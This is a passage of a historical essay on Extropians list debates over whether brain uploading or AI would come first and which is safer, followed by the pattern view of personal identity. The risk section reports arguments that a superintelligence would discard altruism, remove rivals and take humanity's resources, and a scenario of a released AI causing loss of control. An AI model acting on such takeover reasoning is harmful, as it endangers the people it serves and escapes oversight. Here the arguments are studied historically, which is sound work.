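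Brown accepted Hanson's point that uploading didn't strictly depend on nanotechnology. But he thought that simple nanotechnology would very likely arrive first, and that without it there would be no cheap uploads in the twenty-first century. If he was right, the order of uploads and AI depends on which of them nanotechnology helps more. It would improve brain scanning and supply cheap computers powerful enough to run uploads, but AI researchers could use those computers too.

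Hanson answered that he wasn't sure anyone knew much about how nanotechnology would change the relative rates of progress. Brown agreed that nobody knew in detail, but didn't think this was a reason to leave it out. He wrote that it would be very hard to judge how plausible any scenario was until somebody had done the difficult research on how these technologies affect one another. This applied to his own dates as much as to Hanson's.

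## What later brain research and AI showed about the order

AI is now far ahead of uploading. By late 2026, AI systems can hold conversations, prove new theorems and finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person many hours. Nobody has uploaded a person or a mouse, and the best models of a worm with 300 neurons reproduce only a few of its behaviours. Hanson's forecast therefore looks wrong, though some of his reasons have held up better. AI also didn't arrive by the route that either Yudkowsky or Leitl expected.

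### The 2008 roadmap

Hanson, Merkle and Leitl took part in a workshop in Oxford in May 2007 on what it would take to emulate a human brain. Sandberg and Bostrom turned the discussions into a roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), which addressed the questions about scanning and computing that Hanson had asked Sandberg on the list in 2000.

The roadmap ranks brain models on eleven levels of detail, from a few large functional modules down to quantum states. In an informal poll, most participants thought an emulation would need a level between 4 and 6. The table shows how much computing power a human brain would need at levels 3 to 6. It also gives the earliest year in which $1 million would buy that much, depending on whether prices follow the trend for supercomputers or the slower one for ordinary computers.

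| Level | What the model tracks | Operations per second | Supercomputer trend | Ordinary computer trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | 2008 | 2023 |
| 4 | The firing of each neuron | 10^18 | 2019 | 2042 |
| 5 | Electrical currents and ion channels within each neuron | 10^22 | 2033 | 2068 |
| 6 | Neurotransmitters and other small molecules as well | 10^25 | 2044 | 2087 |

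Hanson's 1994 figure of 10^15 matches level 3, which most of the workshop thought too coarse. Leitl's figure of 10^20 falls between levels 4 and 5. The participants also wanted scans that could show details as small as 5 nanometres, two hundred times finer than the one micron Sandberg had suggested in 2000.

Levels 4 and 6 differ by a factor of ten million, so it matters a great deal how much of a neuron's chemistry a model can leave out. Hanson had told the list that most of it was irrelevant. He would be right if brains have what Sandberg and Bostrom called "scale separation", meaning that events on a small scale hardly affect what happens on a larger one. Computers have it, as Brown's example of his old PC showed, but turbulent fluids don't, and if brains are like turbulent fluids, uploading may be impossible. Two participants suspected that the first emulations would have to model protein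 complexes, which would fit Brown's view, but that simpler versions would do once researchers understood the basics, which would fit Hanson's.

The roadmap also qualified Hanson's comparison of uploading to porting software, because researchers would need to understand the brain well enough to know which data mattered and to test whether a model was working.

Sandberg and Bostrom expected the main obstacles to be computing power and money for automated scanning. They also wanted a research push on inferring what neurons and synapses do from images of them. They thought attempts to emulate an invertebrate could start immediately, and that human emulation was possible before the middle of the century if level 5 was detailed enough. They mentioned the risk that AI would overtake emulation.

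### Leitl's worm

In 1999 Leitl proposed uploading a nematode worm to find out how much detail a brain model needs. The obvious candidate was *C. elegans*. Biologists had published a map of its wiring in 1986 after 15 years' work, using several animals to piece it together. Researchers now have about ten maps of the worm's wiring, and an ordinary computer can easily run a model of its whole nervous system. But Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) found in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that no model yet reproduces the worm's full range of behaviour.

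One of the most ambitious attempts is BAAIWorm, which a Chinese team published in 2024. It models 136 of the worm's neurons in fine detail, with 14 types of ion channel, and connects them to a simulated body with 96 muscles. The team checked five of the model neurons against electrical recordings from real ones and estimated the rest from those five. It then adjusted the connection strengths until the network's activity resembled recordings from living worms. The simulated worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical much as a real one does, but the model covers no other behaviour.

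The main thing missing is data. One large set of recordings from freely moving worms covers about 150 neurons in the head for 16 minutes per animal, at fewer than two measurements a second. Another team used light to activate neurons one at a time and recorded how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often did not follow the wiring diagram, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside the synapses. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no simulation of the worm includes its neuropeptides, a large family of such chemicals.

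Bradbury and Finney had worried about this in 2000, when they doubted that the shapes and connections of neurons would be enough. The worm may exaggerate the problem, because it relies unusually heavily on other kinds of signals and some of its neurons don't fire the electrical pulses that human neurons do. Even so, Leitl's test is unfinished, and hardware is no longer the obstacle.

### The fruit fly

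The best result for Hanson's side has been the map of an adult female fruit fly's brain that researchers published in 2024. It includes about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Software traced the neurons through stacks of electron microscope images, and people spent 33 person-years correcting its mistakes. Merkle had proposed this combination of slicing, microscopy and automatic tracing in 1989, and recommended starting with something like a fruit fly.

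Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the map into a running model with very simple neurons. Each one adds up its inputs, gradually loses charge, and fires when the total passes a threshold. The team took the connections from the map and used earlier predictions of each neuron's chemical type to decide whether it excites or inhibits others. The only number left to adjust was the strength per synapse, which they set so that strong activity in the fly's sugar sensors produced about 80% of the maximum response in a neuron that extends the fly's feeding tube.

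The model predicted which neurons would respond to various tastes and touches, and what would happen if particular cells were silenced or activated. Experiments on living flies agreed with 91% of 164 predictions. This supports both Hanson's comparison with porting and his plan to throw away most of the detail inside neurons.

This support is limited because the tests concentrated on two well-studied circuits, for feeding and for cleaning the antennae. The model's neurons stay silent until something stimulates them, and it leaves out learning, hormones and the direct electrical connections between cells. The tests also used other flies, since mapping had destroyed the original. They therefore show that the model acts like a fruit fly, but not that it preserves anything peculiar to one individual, which is what matters to someone who wants to be uploaded.

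In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu is head of engineering, announced that it had "uploaded" a fly. Its video shows a virtual fly walking towards food, stopping to clean itself, and eating. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported the announcement as a complete brain emulation connected to a virtual body.

Eon Systems' own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest. Every 15 milliseconds, the program turns events in the virtual world into activity in particular sensory neurons and runs Shiu's brain model. It then reads the output of a few of the neurons that carry commands to the body, of which a real fly has more than 1,000. Those outputs steer controllers that had already learned to walk by imitating real flies. Staff chose by hand how strongly a neuron's firing affects,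 for example, turning speed. The simulated visual system has almost no influence on the virtual fly's behavior.

A team led by Bing Wen Brunton at the University of Washington soon showed that a walking virtual fly proves little. In *The digital sphinx*, they connected a model of a worm's nervous system to a virtual fly body and trained an artificial neural network to translate between the two. The fly walked, even though worms have no legs. Reviewers agreed with the warning but pointed out that the team hadn't tried replacing the worm's wiring with random connections, which would show whether the wiring contributed anything. One reviewer noted that worms also move rhythmically, so their circuits might have helped the fly walk.

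The sphinx doesn't reproduce Eon's method exactly. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reported that Eon had also used reinforcement learning, or training by reward, to join its parts, whereas Eon Systems described links set by hand and controllers trained by imitation. Either way, the controllers supply the leg movements, so the video is weak evidence that the brain model is right. The 164 predictions are much better evidence. Shiu conceded to The Transmitter that the result was "not a full blown copy of a fly".

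### The distance to a human brain

The largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain. It contains some 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, but people have checked the tracing of only a small fraction of the neurons. Modellers have built detailed simulations of mouse cortex using algorithms to infer many of the connections. A piece this small produces no behaviour, so modellers can compare a model of it only with recorded brain activity. For humans, the largest comparable sample is about a millionth of a brain, with 104 fully checked neurons.

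Zanichelli, Shiu and colleagues estimated that mapping cost $16,500 per neuron for the original worm map and about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 each, the roughly 10^11 neurons in a human brain would cost $10 trillion, and mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace. Merkle's budget of $1 billion allowed about one cent per neuron. His estimate of the data was much closer. He expected about 10^22 bits of raw images, roughly half the 2025 estimate for a human brain.

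Computing power has been less of an obstacle than the roadmap predicted. Large clusters of graphics processors have already run networks approaching the size of a human brain, though with simplified neurons and wiring not copied from a real person. For mammals, memory and the connections between chips now limit simulations more than processing speed does. Zanichelli and colleagues considered the shortage of biological data a more fundamental problem, because nobody can reliably work out what a neuron does from its structure. So Hanson's scenario of powerful computers with nothing yet to run on them came true for brain models too.

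### How AI got ahead

The AI systems that overtook uploading are mostly neural networks trained on human writing. A computer gives the network a passage of text, compares its guess at the next word with the real one, and adjusts the network's internal numbers slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess. After a vast number of adjustments, the network can answer questions, translate and write programs. Further training rewards useful answers and completed tasks.

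Yudkowsky was right that AI would come first, but nobody designed it the way he had planned. The method that worked was neural networks, which he had considered a last resort.

Leitl came closer, since training is also an automatic search that doesn't require anyone to understand the result. But training calculates which way to change each number, whereas his breeding relied on random variation. His recipe also lacked the vast amount of human writing that present systems learn from. Blenkinsop also deserves some credit, because AI companies now make money much as the owner of his robots would, by paying for expensive training once and copying the result cheaply.

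Hanson's premise that designing a mind from scratch is extremely hard may still be true, because nobody has done it. AI developers avoided the problem by training models instead. Like uploading, training copies something without requiring anyone to understand it, but it copies what people write rather than their brains.

Zanichelli and colleagues explained how a trained network differs from an upload using the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary doesn't mention, it would probably make one up. An emulation of the writer's brain would either have the memory or report that it was missing. The difference usually doesn't matter to an employer. Hanson's argument about wages depended only on a machine being able to do a person's work, so AI that learned from human writing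 can take the jobs he expected uploads to fill.

This weakens the case for paying for an upload, as Bradbury had warned. Zanichelli and colleagues estimated that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

Neither the fly map nor the language models used nanotechnology, which both sides had treated as decisive at some point. This supports Hanson's later position that brain scanning could go ahead without it, though nobody has yet scanned a whole human brain this way.

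### Whether AI will speed up uploading

Merkle had expected detailed brain maps to help AI researchers, but so far AI has done more to help brain mapping. Much of the fall in mapping costs came from AI that traces neurons through images. Zanichelli and colleagues considered further progress in such software essential for mapping mammalian brains. They expected it to improve tracing, error correction, data compression and the choice of what to scan.

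AI can do less to make up for missing measurements. One team trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict a worm's brain activity for roughly 20 steps of about 0.7 seconds each. Based on how quickly extra data improved the predictions, the team estimated that predicting 180 steps would take recordings from about 8,400 worms. Better software might reduce that number, but researchers would still have to make the recordings. No current method can record every neuron at once in a living mammal, and Zanichelli and colleagues expected this to remain true for the foreseeable future. They proposed first learning how structure determines function in small animals, then using that knowledge to interpret maps of larger brains.

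### Hanson's view since 2023

Before language models became widely useful, Hanson put AI much further off than his argument that emulation would come first required. He thought it was at least a century away and perhaps several, according to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. In *The Age of Em*, a talk about his book of the same name, he explained that he based such figures on asking AI researchers with at least 20 years' experience what share of the distance to human ability their field had covered in that time. They typically answered 5 to 10%, with no sign of acceleration, which implies two to four centuries to cover the whole distance. He expected the technology for emulation within roughly a century.

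The method assumes that progress will continue at the same rate, and that experts can judge how much work it takes to reach a goal nobody has reached. Training on human writing turned out to be a much faster approach, at least for a large part of that work.

In 2024 Hanson still expected emulations to arrive before other forms of cheap artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to a footnote in the online guide *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* "Cheap" here means that the AI can do nearly all jobs for less than a person costs, so AI that does some jobs well does not refute his forecast. The guide itself argues that the opposite order is more likely, because studying the brain's components would probably show engineers how to build a brain-like AI before anyone could copy a particular brain exactly.

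### What would still count as uploads coming first

Hanson would be right only if somebody scanned a person and produced a model that could do that person's job before AI could do most human work at a competitive price. The 2008 roadmap's criteria for success include a similar standard, whether an emulation can fill an ordinary social role. Uploads could now come first only if AI progress stalled, or people stopped it, for long enough for researchers to map a human brain and work out what its neurons do. If AI took over that research and solved those problems, uploads would have come second.

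Passing a more modest test would show that uploading was getting closer. Sandberg and Bostrom suggested training an animal such as a snail or an insect, scanning it, and checking whether the emulation responds as the animal had learned to. None of the worm, fly or mouse models described here has passed that test.

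## Whether uploading people was safer than building AI

Den Otter wanted uploads to come first because he expected a superintelligent AI to kill him. His argument with Yudkowsky over dates was part of a longer one about safety. In March 1999, den Otter wrote that a rational person would delay the Singularity at almost any cost until he could "transcend", the list's word for becoming a superintelligence oneself. In a July message, which Brown quoted on the 22nd, he proposed a way to do it. People should concentrate on uploading, and once it worked, everyone involved in the project should upload at the same moment so nobody could get ahead of the rest.

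### Why an AI might not spare people

Den Otter gave his reasons on 27 July, and Yudkowsky quoted and answered them the next day. Den Otter argued that a superintelligence would find humans slow, predictable and messy, and would respect them about as much as people respect ants. He thought altruism and honour evolved because humans are weak and have to cooperate, and that a machine that could rewrite itself would discard such habits, if it ever had them. It would also notice that humans might create rivals, so it would try to control everything.

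More replied that by the same reasoning, adults should keep children ignorant to avoid competition. He thought that even a superintelligence would benefit from having more people to trade with. Den Otter answered that a mind able to enlarge itself could make whatever it lacked, so other minds would be worth nothing to it. Their value would in fact be negative, since they would use up resources and might attack. More's argument gives a reason for a superintelligence to deal with people, but not for it to leave them their land and energy if it could take them. More accepted that some superintelligences might want to wipe people out, and he too preferred improving human minds to building independent AIs. He wrote that he had no interest in being replaced by something better and wanted to become something better himself.

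### Uploading everyone at once

Den Otter imagined uploading a group of perhaps 600 or 6,000 people. Researchers would first test the procedure on animals, then on human volunteers, preferably people who didn't grasp what an upload could become. He thought keen gamers would be eager to volunteer. A security system would stop anyone from secretly uploading early. After uploading, each member would test improvements on slow-running copies of themselves and adopt those that worked, while AIs without consciousness kept the members roughly equal. He admitted that this arrangement could not last and that it would be "every upload for himself" sooner or later.

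Yudkowsky asked whether the test copies would mind being killed. Den Otter suggested removing their free will or merging with them afterwards, and added that a slow copy couldn't do much about it anyway. This answer fit awkwardly with his plan, which was meant to keep him from being at the mercy of a faster mind.

Yudkowsky thought the idea bordered on the absurd. He wrote that, on his dates, den Otter would have to prevent a nanotechnological war for 45 years and AI for 40, and keep dictators and everyone on the list from uploading themselves for 20. Den Otter replied that he had to prevent war and AI only until the first uploads, which cut those figures to 25 and 20 years. He called the task extremely hard but not impossible, and wanted to turn to AI only if everything else failed.

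The next objection was that the first uploads would be "suicide volunteers". A rough, destructive scan would probably become available before a perfect, harmless one, and den Otter refused to use destructive scans because he didn't think a copy would be him. Even after a perfect scan, most of the danger would remain, since the upload would still have to raise its own intelligence far beyond the human level. Successfully uploading an ape would not show whether a person could survive that increase.

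Keeping the group's members equal looks harder still. In June 1999, Yudkowsky had pointed out that whoever can upload one person can get a Singularity by speeding that person up. By March 2000, he was calling upgrading "an inherently runaway process". Each improvement makes the next one easier, so a member's small lead grows, and the first to rewrite their own source code ends up in charge. Den Otter's unconscious AIs would have had to police minds that were becoming cleverer than they were, and he never explained how they could.

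### Whether to trust an upload or an AI

Yudkowsky said he would rather trust an AI than an upload, even an upload of himself, and even from a purely selfish standpoint. He argued that human minds are messy and didn't evolve to tolerate changes to their architecture. He gave the example of people with damage to the right side of the brain who don't know that one of their arms is paralysed. They explain away their failure to move it and get angry when contradicted. An upload that altered itself might go wrong in a similar way and be unable to notice. He thought a "clean, elegant" AI, designed from the start to be changed, would have a better chance.

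Den Otter saw no reason to trust an AI more than the flawed people who programmed it. He expected the original program to contain bugs, which might grow in unpredictable ways as the AI modified itself. He also thought somebody might sneak in a virus, or the military might develop AI first. Yudkowsky's comparison also depends on the AI having a clean design, which the neural networks that later overtook uploading lack.

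In September 1999 Yudkowsky also argued that if an upload of den Otter could keep any of its motives while becoming a superintelligence, a programmer could use the same pattern to make a reliably benevolent AI. Hanson's comparison with porting software suggests why this might fail. Uploading copies a person's motives without anyone having to understand them, whereas the programmer would have to know what to write. Yudkowsky's argument works only if nobody can keep a motive intact through so many changes without first understanding it, which may be true but which he didn't show.

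Den Otter's position contradicted itself. Yudkowsky pointed out that if every rational superintelligence sheds altruism and removes its rivals, uploads will do so too. Den Otter answered that uploads of equal strength would probably compromise instead of fighting. That might protect the uploads from each other, but to protect everyone else he relied on "fanatical altruists" among them, even though he expected a superintelligence to discard altruism.

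### The odds

Both men put numbers on their positions:

| Date | Who | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 July 1999 | Yudkowsky | Den Otter is among the first six people to upload | one in a billion; 1% if "extremely optimistic" |
| 25 July 1999 | Yudkowsky | AIs are benevolent | 10% if "extremely pessimistic" |
| 27 July 1999 | Den Otter | People survive if a large group uploads together | over 10% for everyone, up to 50% for the group |
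| 28 July 1999 | Yudkowsky | Superintelligences are benevolent | 50% |
| January 2000 | Den Otter | AIs cause human extinction | 50%, for lack of evidence |
| March 2000 | Yudkowsky | Building an AI turns out well | 10–70% |
| March 2000 | Yudkowsky | A given member of a group of 1,000 benefits from uploading | at most 0.1% |
| March 2000 | Den Otter | A given upload survives | 10–70% |

Yudkowsky concluded from the two July figures, 1% and 10%, that it was ten times better to concentrate on AI. Hughes quoted the calculation and accepted the 1%, but asked why superintelligent AIs were likely to be benevolent.

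Even if both figures are right, the calculation is flawed because they measure different things. The 10% is the chance that AIs treat people well, while the 1% is the chance that den Otter gets one of six places, which is a survival rate only if the six uploads kill or abandon everybody else. In March 1999, Yudkowsky had called the chance that some people transcend with their selves intact while others die "effectively zero", since a person whose self survived wouldn't kill fellow humans. On that view, it hardly matters who goes first. The 10% should be compared with the chance that the first uploads stay decent, which he left out.

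He also left out whether either technology would arrive in time. Yudkowsky addressed this in later posts, and most of his case depends on it. He imagined that without his own intervention, a nanotechnological war would come first, then AI, then uploading. He wrote that he would be "a big uploading fan" if uploading came before AI. On 1 August, he said that his percentage chance of building AI before nanotechnology arrived was falling into the 30s. Multiplying that by an even chance that the AI would be benevolent gives a 15 to 20% chance of success. Den Otter's estimate for his own plan, over 10% for everyone, is not far below. The tenfold advantage disappears unless one rejects den Otter's figure, which he had not derived from anything.

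Den Otter also complained that Yudkowsky treated the odds as fixed when AI researchers were helping to set them. He thought uploading could become the more likely path if some of the best-known researchers switched to it. Yudkowsky didn't think any number of defectors would be enough.

By January 2000 den Otter was also assuming an even chance that AI would cause human extinction. "That's good enough for me!" Yudkowsky replied. They agreed on this number but disagreed about what would happen if everyone waited. Den Otter thought the whole dispute depended on the likelihood of a nuclear or nanotechnological war within about 30 years. The world had gone more than 50 years without a nuclear war, and he expected most people to survive one, whereas a hostile AI would kill everybody. Yudkowsky thought nanotechnology would let one person in a laboratory build a complete arsenal in hours, with no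 balance of power to restrain anyone. The nanotechnology he expected in 2015 still hasn't arrived, so waiting has been less dangerous than he feared.

The argument resumed in March 2000 with new estimates. Yudkowsky now wanted an AI he called a "Sysop", which would work like a computer's operating system and stop the minds living under it from harming each other. He had pulled his first estimate of success, 30%, "out of thin air", but he defended a range of 10 to 70%. He argued that an estimate below 10% would require definite knowledge about the goals of such minds, which nobody had.

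Yudkowsky's 0.1% ceiling for uploading assumed that exactly one member of a group of 1,000 would win. Den Otter replied that the uploads could deter each other from attacking, as nuclear powers do. If *c* is the chance of a lasting truce, and otherwise one upload survives, each member's chance of survival is *c* + (1 − *c*)/1,000. Even a 1% chance of a lasting truce raises this to about 1.1%, eleven times Yudkowsky's ceiling. He was willing to give a truce between equals a 20 to 40% chance of holding, so to keep his 0.1% he had to be almost certain that the group would never reach equal power. His argument about runaway upgrading is a good reason to doubt that it would, but not to be more than 99.9% sure that it wouldn't. He was less cautious about uploads than he demanded that pessimists be about AI.

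Den Otter also suggested building three to ten AIs and carrying out only what a majority voted for, as the computers in a passenger jet do. Yudkowsky wanted any such redundancy inside one mind and wrote that several minds with the same architecture were "just asking for trouble".

### The premises behind Yudkowsky's trust in AI

In July 1999 Yudkowsky called altruism "the default state of intelligence". He argued that selfishness is a complicated product of evolution, and that a mind built without it would try to make the correct choice. Den Otter thought this was common sense and that Yudkowsky should call it something other than altruism. It was not the same as kindness to humans. Yudkowsky wrote that it wasn't his job to care whether humanity survived, and that he wouldn't mind if AIs exterminated him because he was no longer useful to their goals, which he shared. Even if he was right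 about altruism, an altruistic AI might not have kept anyone alive, which helps explain why he still put the chance of benevolence at 50%.

Yudkowsky later dropped the premise. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (June 2001), he treated benevolence as something a designer has to build into an AI's goals, though he still described selfishness as an evolved trait. In a December 2004 post to another mailing list, SL4, he said he had been mistaken about "the inevitable benevolence of SIs" (superintelligences). He blamed this partly on having been told repeatedly in his youth that intelligence had nothing to do with morality. He thought this was wrong about humans, and arguing against it had led him to make the opposite mistake about AIs. By the time the economist Bryan Caplan criticised his case for worrying about AI on Econlib (2016), one of its premises was that AIs are not automatically nice. Caplan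 called this a flimsy reason to worry, since no creature is automatically nice.

Yudkowsky's other premise was that AI would advance quickly. In *Navigating nano, AI, and uploading*, he admitted that he might be worrying too little about people misusing AI. But he guessed that a self-improving AI would make a "sharp snap" from below human intelligence to far above it. With luck, the early versions would be too stupid to do much damage, the final one would be too clever for anyone to control, and the stages between would be brief. AI has instead spent years in those intermediate stages, where it is useful but people can also misuse it.

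### Converting people before the AI arrives

Leitl agreed with Yudkowsky that AI was easier than uploading, and with den Otter that AI might be fatal. In May 2001, in a thread about keeping AI at bay, Leitl wrote that if somebody bred an AI and released it onto the network, people could soon lose control and might then die as an unintended side effect of the new machines' activity.

He therefore wanted to make humanity less vulnerable before such an AI appeared. Researchers would find a more efficient way to run a brain model, and people would convert to it after death, or earlier once the method was reliable. He expected the uploads to evolve until nobody could tell them from AIs, and they would then no longer have to fear being replaced.

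Those who refused to convert would probably die when the uploads began to restructure the world. Leitl wondered whether to respect their choice or upload them by force, let them try it for a day or two, and then let them end their lives if they didn't like it. He didn't suggest offering them their old bodies back. He also worried that those who converted early might grow impatient and refuse to wait for the rest, "in which case we're dead meat, too". His plan also needed time, and he didn't say how to stop someone from breeding an AI in the meantime.

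### Emlyn's fear of the first uploads

A list member called Emlyn had reached the same worry in July 2000 from Hanson's economics. Hanson expected the first few thousand uploads, or even the first few tens, to dominate the upload economy through their copies. Emlyn feared that these first uploads would decide who else got uploaded and who became "worm food". Copies might also conspire, using a private signal that the person had chosen before being frozen. Any odd mention of the number 637, for example, could help them recognise each other's messages.

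To get into the first wave of uploads, Emlyn was prepared, as a frozen cryonics patient, to accept a destructive scan with a 10% chance of working. Hanson pointed out that this meant a 90% chance of dying for good, and advised getting rich and waiting for a reliable procedure. Emlyn agreed that this was sensible if uploads stayed at roughly human ability, but asked somebody to defend that assumption. If heavily copied uploads made themselves much more intelligent, money wouldn't help the people who had waited.

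Hanson asked whether Emlyn thought there was more than a 90% chance that the first uploads would kill those who waited, and whether Emlyn expected this because Emlyn would do the same. He joked about starting an "Anyone but Emlyn" faction, and Emlyn responded with a mock campaign slogan that ended "Upload me." Hanson's threshold is about right, because a scan with a 10% chance of survival is worth accepting only if waiting offers a lower chance. But he asked only about the uploads' motives and did not answer the question about their abilities.

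### What the participants think now

More, Sandberg, Yudkowsky and the transhumanist Natasha Vita-More met online in January 2026 to debate the future of AI. According to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), whose writer openly sides with the supporters of AI, Yudkowsky now believes that a superintelligence built with present methods will inevitably kill everyone. He argues that nobody can see how language models work internally, and he regards his earlier project of designing a friendly AI as a failure. He proposed a treaty under which the United States and China would be ready to bomb data centres in countries that broke it. In 1999 Yudkowsky had called trying to slow the Singularity reckless to the point of suicide, while den Otter wanted to hold AI back at almost any cost.

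Max More has moved the other way, at least in emphasis. He had preferred enhancing humans to building independent AIs, but in 2026 he stressed the danger of not using AI, arguing that ageing is killing everyone now alive and that AI might help to stop it. Other participants recommended several layers of imperfect safeguards instead of the near-perfect safety Yudkowsky demanded. A few months earlier, in *Why Yudkowsky is probably wrong*, John Clark (2025), another veteran of the list, had endorsed a rebuttal of Yudkowsky's conclusion by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who accepted that nobody can rule out extinction but saw no good argument that it would happen.

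The old alternative came up again in 2026, with the suggestion that people might be safer augmenting their own brains or merging with powerful AI if nobody can align it. Yudkowsky was still sceptical.

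## The view that a copy is you

Den Otter refused destructive scanning because he didn't think the resulting mind would be him. Other Extropians, who held the pattern view, thought it would be. On this view, a person is a pattern of mental processing and survives wherever that pattern continues. Most of their arguments and examples come from Moravec's 1986 essay or closely resemble those in it.

### Moravec's message

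Moravec began with an opponent who agrees that a machine could think and act exactly as he does, but calls the result a "self-deluded imposter". He named this position body identity because it ties a person to the stuff of one particular body. His own position, pattern identity, defines a person as the pattern and process going on in the head and body. He wrote, "If the process is preserved, I am preserved," and dismissed the rest as "mere jelly".

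Moravec compared the two positions using an imaginary matter transmitter, a fax machine for solid objects. It scans a traveller, knocking out their atoms one at a time, and sends a description to a receiver that builds a duplicate from local atoms. If nobody has switched on the receiver, the traveller is dead. A believer in body identity concludes that the machine kills the traveller every time, and that a working receiver only adds an imposter. He answered that the pattern moves from the dissolving body, through the beam and into the new body without ever ceasing to exist.

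If two receivers pick up the signal, two people step out. Moravec thought that at least one of them seems to be a mere copy only because every person so far has had exactly one body. He asked how many messages there are when he types "I am not jelly" and the words travel through his computer into thousands of printed books. He thought it "most useful" to count one message, which lasts until every written version is gone and nobody can reconstruct it from memory. That may be useful for messages because readers don't mind which printed copy they get, but a person facing destruction might care a great deal about which copy survives.

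Moravec accepted that two running copies of a person would diverge and eventually become two people. He held that destroying one at the instant the copy arrives kills nobody, because everything the traveller might have thought or done is still possible. If both live separately for a year, however, he considered destroying either to be murder. He compared finding the line between these cases to deciding when a fetus becomes a person.

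Moravec also held that a simulated person would survive as the same pattern if the program were rewritten to reach the same results by completely different steps. The young Gauss took a different route of this kind when he added the numbers from 1 to 100 by treating them as fifty pairs that each sum to 101. Moravec then wondered whether a person described in a book, whose future follows from what is on the page, might have experiences even if nobody ran the description. He left the question open, but it is awkward for his view, because if the answer is yes, there is little reason to build a computer to run the simulation.

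Another of his proposals fits poorly with the definition of a person as the process in their head. A computer worn like a pair of glasses would watch its owner for years, learn to predict every response, and take over the owner's life when the owner died. It might fool friends on the telephone, but it would have no memory of anything the owner never revealed. Under that definition, a good imitation of the owner's behaviour is not enough unless it somehow recreates the process.

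### Ross and staying awake

In David Ross's 1992 *Extropy* article, nanomachines enter through the bloodstream and replace the brain's neurons. A program inside each artificial neuron interacts with the neighbouring cells just as the original neuron did, until every synapse has become information in a computer. Ross also thought that intelligence depended more on a system's complexity than on its speed, so even a simple computer with enough memory could run a mind, only more slowly.

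Ross wanted the patient awake because someone who will be unconscious during the procedure cannot be sure beforehand of surviving it. The critic John Filiss quoted this argument in an essay published by The Anarchist Library and replied that staying awake proves nothing, because the patient would feel normal either way. Moravec's push-button test has the same weakness, although Moravec didn't think survival depended on being awake.

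Moravec had pointed out that the body constantly replaces its matter while the person lives on. Filiss objected that the pattern changes too, for instance when neurons die, so anyone who holds the pattern view has to say how much change a person can survive.

### Clark's adjective

John Clark gave the list its best-known version of the view in September 1997. He said he was an adjective, not a noun, and that he was the way matter behaves when it is organised "in a John K Clark way". He added that only one piece of matter currently behaved like that, but this might change.

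Yudkowsky saved the remark in his collection of quotations and replied with a puzzle. Suppose a person is a program, and an original and a copy run in perfect step. Somebody slowly swaps each element of the original for the matching element of the copy, without disturbing either. Is the person now the original made of copied code, or the copy made of original code? Which were they halfway through the swap? Yudkowsky gave no answer. The puzzle disappears on Clark's view, because one person was running twice the whole time. Anyone who counts two people has to explain what distinguished them during the swap.

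In *Does a copy know?*, Clark (1997) argued from physics that atoms have no individuality, so they cannot give us any. He held that two objects whose atoms match as closely as quantum mechanics allows are two instances of one object, like copies of an email. He concluded that if his copy was not him, "the soul must exist", and he thought the soul was hogwash.

Clark expected a copy to need far less information than the most a brain could physically hold. He cited the Bekenstein bound, which limits the information inside a sphere to 2.577 × 10^43 bits multiplied by the sphere's mass in kilograms and its radius in metres. For a 1.4-kilogram brain in a sphere with a radius of 7 centimetres, the limit is about 2.5 × 10^42 bits. Merkle had allowed only 10^17 bits for a record of the brain's wiring. Clark also pointed out that nobody worries about losing their identity over a cup of coffee. Merkle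 had made a similar point about a beer.

Another member, Geoff Smith, asked who should get the prize if somebody wins a race and is duplicated before the award ceremony. Clark said to toss a coin, since both have an equal claim, although they would stop being identical once one of them lost. Smith objected that the duplicate has little or no history. Clark answered that the causes that put the duplicate's atoms in place go back to the Big Bang, as the original's do, and that the two share most of those causes. He also accepted the unpleasant consequences of his view, including that his copy would be a serial killer if he were one.

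Clark then told a member called YakWaxx a story in which tiny robots had taken YakWaxx apart last week before he could notice, recorded the position of every atom, and rebuilt him from different atoms five minutes ago. Clark asked whether YakWaxx had any way to know this was false. If not, Clark saw no reason to care whether it was true. Clark believed a person has survived if somebody in the future has their memories and personality and remembers being them, with no thought interrupted.

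### The argument step by step

Put together, Moravec's and Clark's reasoning runs as follows:

1. A person's thoughts, memories and character depend entirely on how their matter is organised and how it behaves. There is no soul.
2. It makes no difference which particular atoms do the work.
3. A good enough copy has the same organisation and behaves in the same way.
4. Anything with the same organisation and behaviour is the same person, whatever its history. **Opponents who accept the first three steps must deny this one.**
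5. So at the moment of copying, the copy is the same person as the original, who survives if only the copy continues.

Clark didn't think his opponents could stop at step 4. When one of them denied attaching importance to specific atoms, Clark replied in *This is just a copy* that the conclusion was unavoidable if the opponent was right. He thought only its atoms or a soul could make an exact copy somebody else.

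An opponent can give at least one other account, in which a person is a particular physical process and the copy is a second process of the same kind. This doesn't require a soul or special atoms. Clark's own comparison allows for it, since two instances of an email carry the same message but are separate files, and deleting one doesn't affect the other. He needed to show that a person is like the message rather than the file. The story about the robots was his best attempt, but it shows only that the rebuilt YakWaxx would notice nothing. If the robots harmed anyone, it was the man they took apart last week, who is no longer there to report it.

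### The volcano

In November 1997 Harvey Newstrom asked Clark whether he would jump into a volcano just because another copy of him would go on living. Clark (1997) replied in *The Copy Paradox* that he couldn't answer, because with really good copying the situation was impossible. If he wanted to jump, the copy would want to jump too, and neither would survive.

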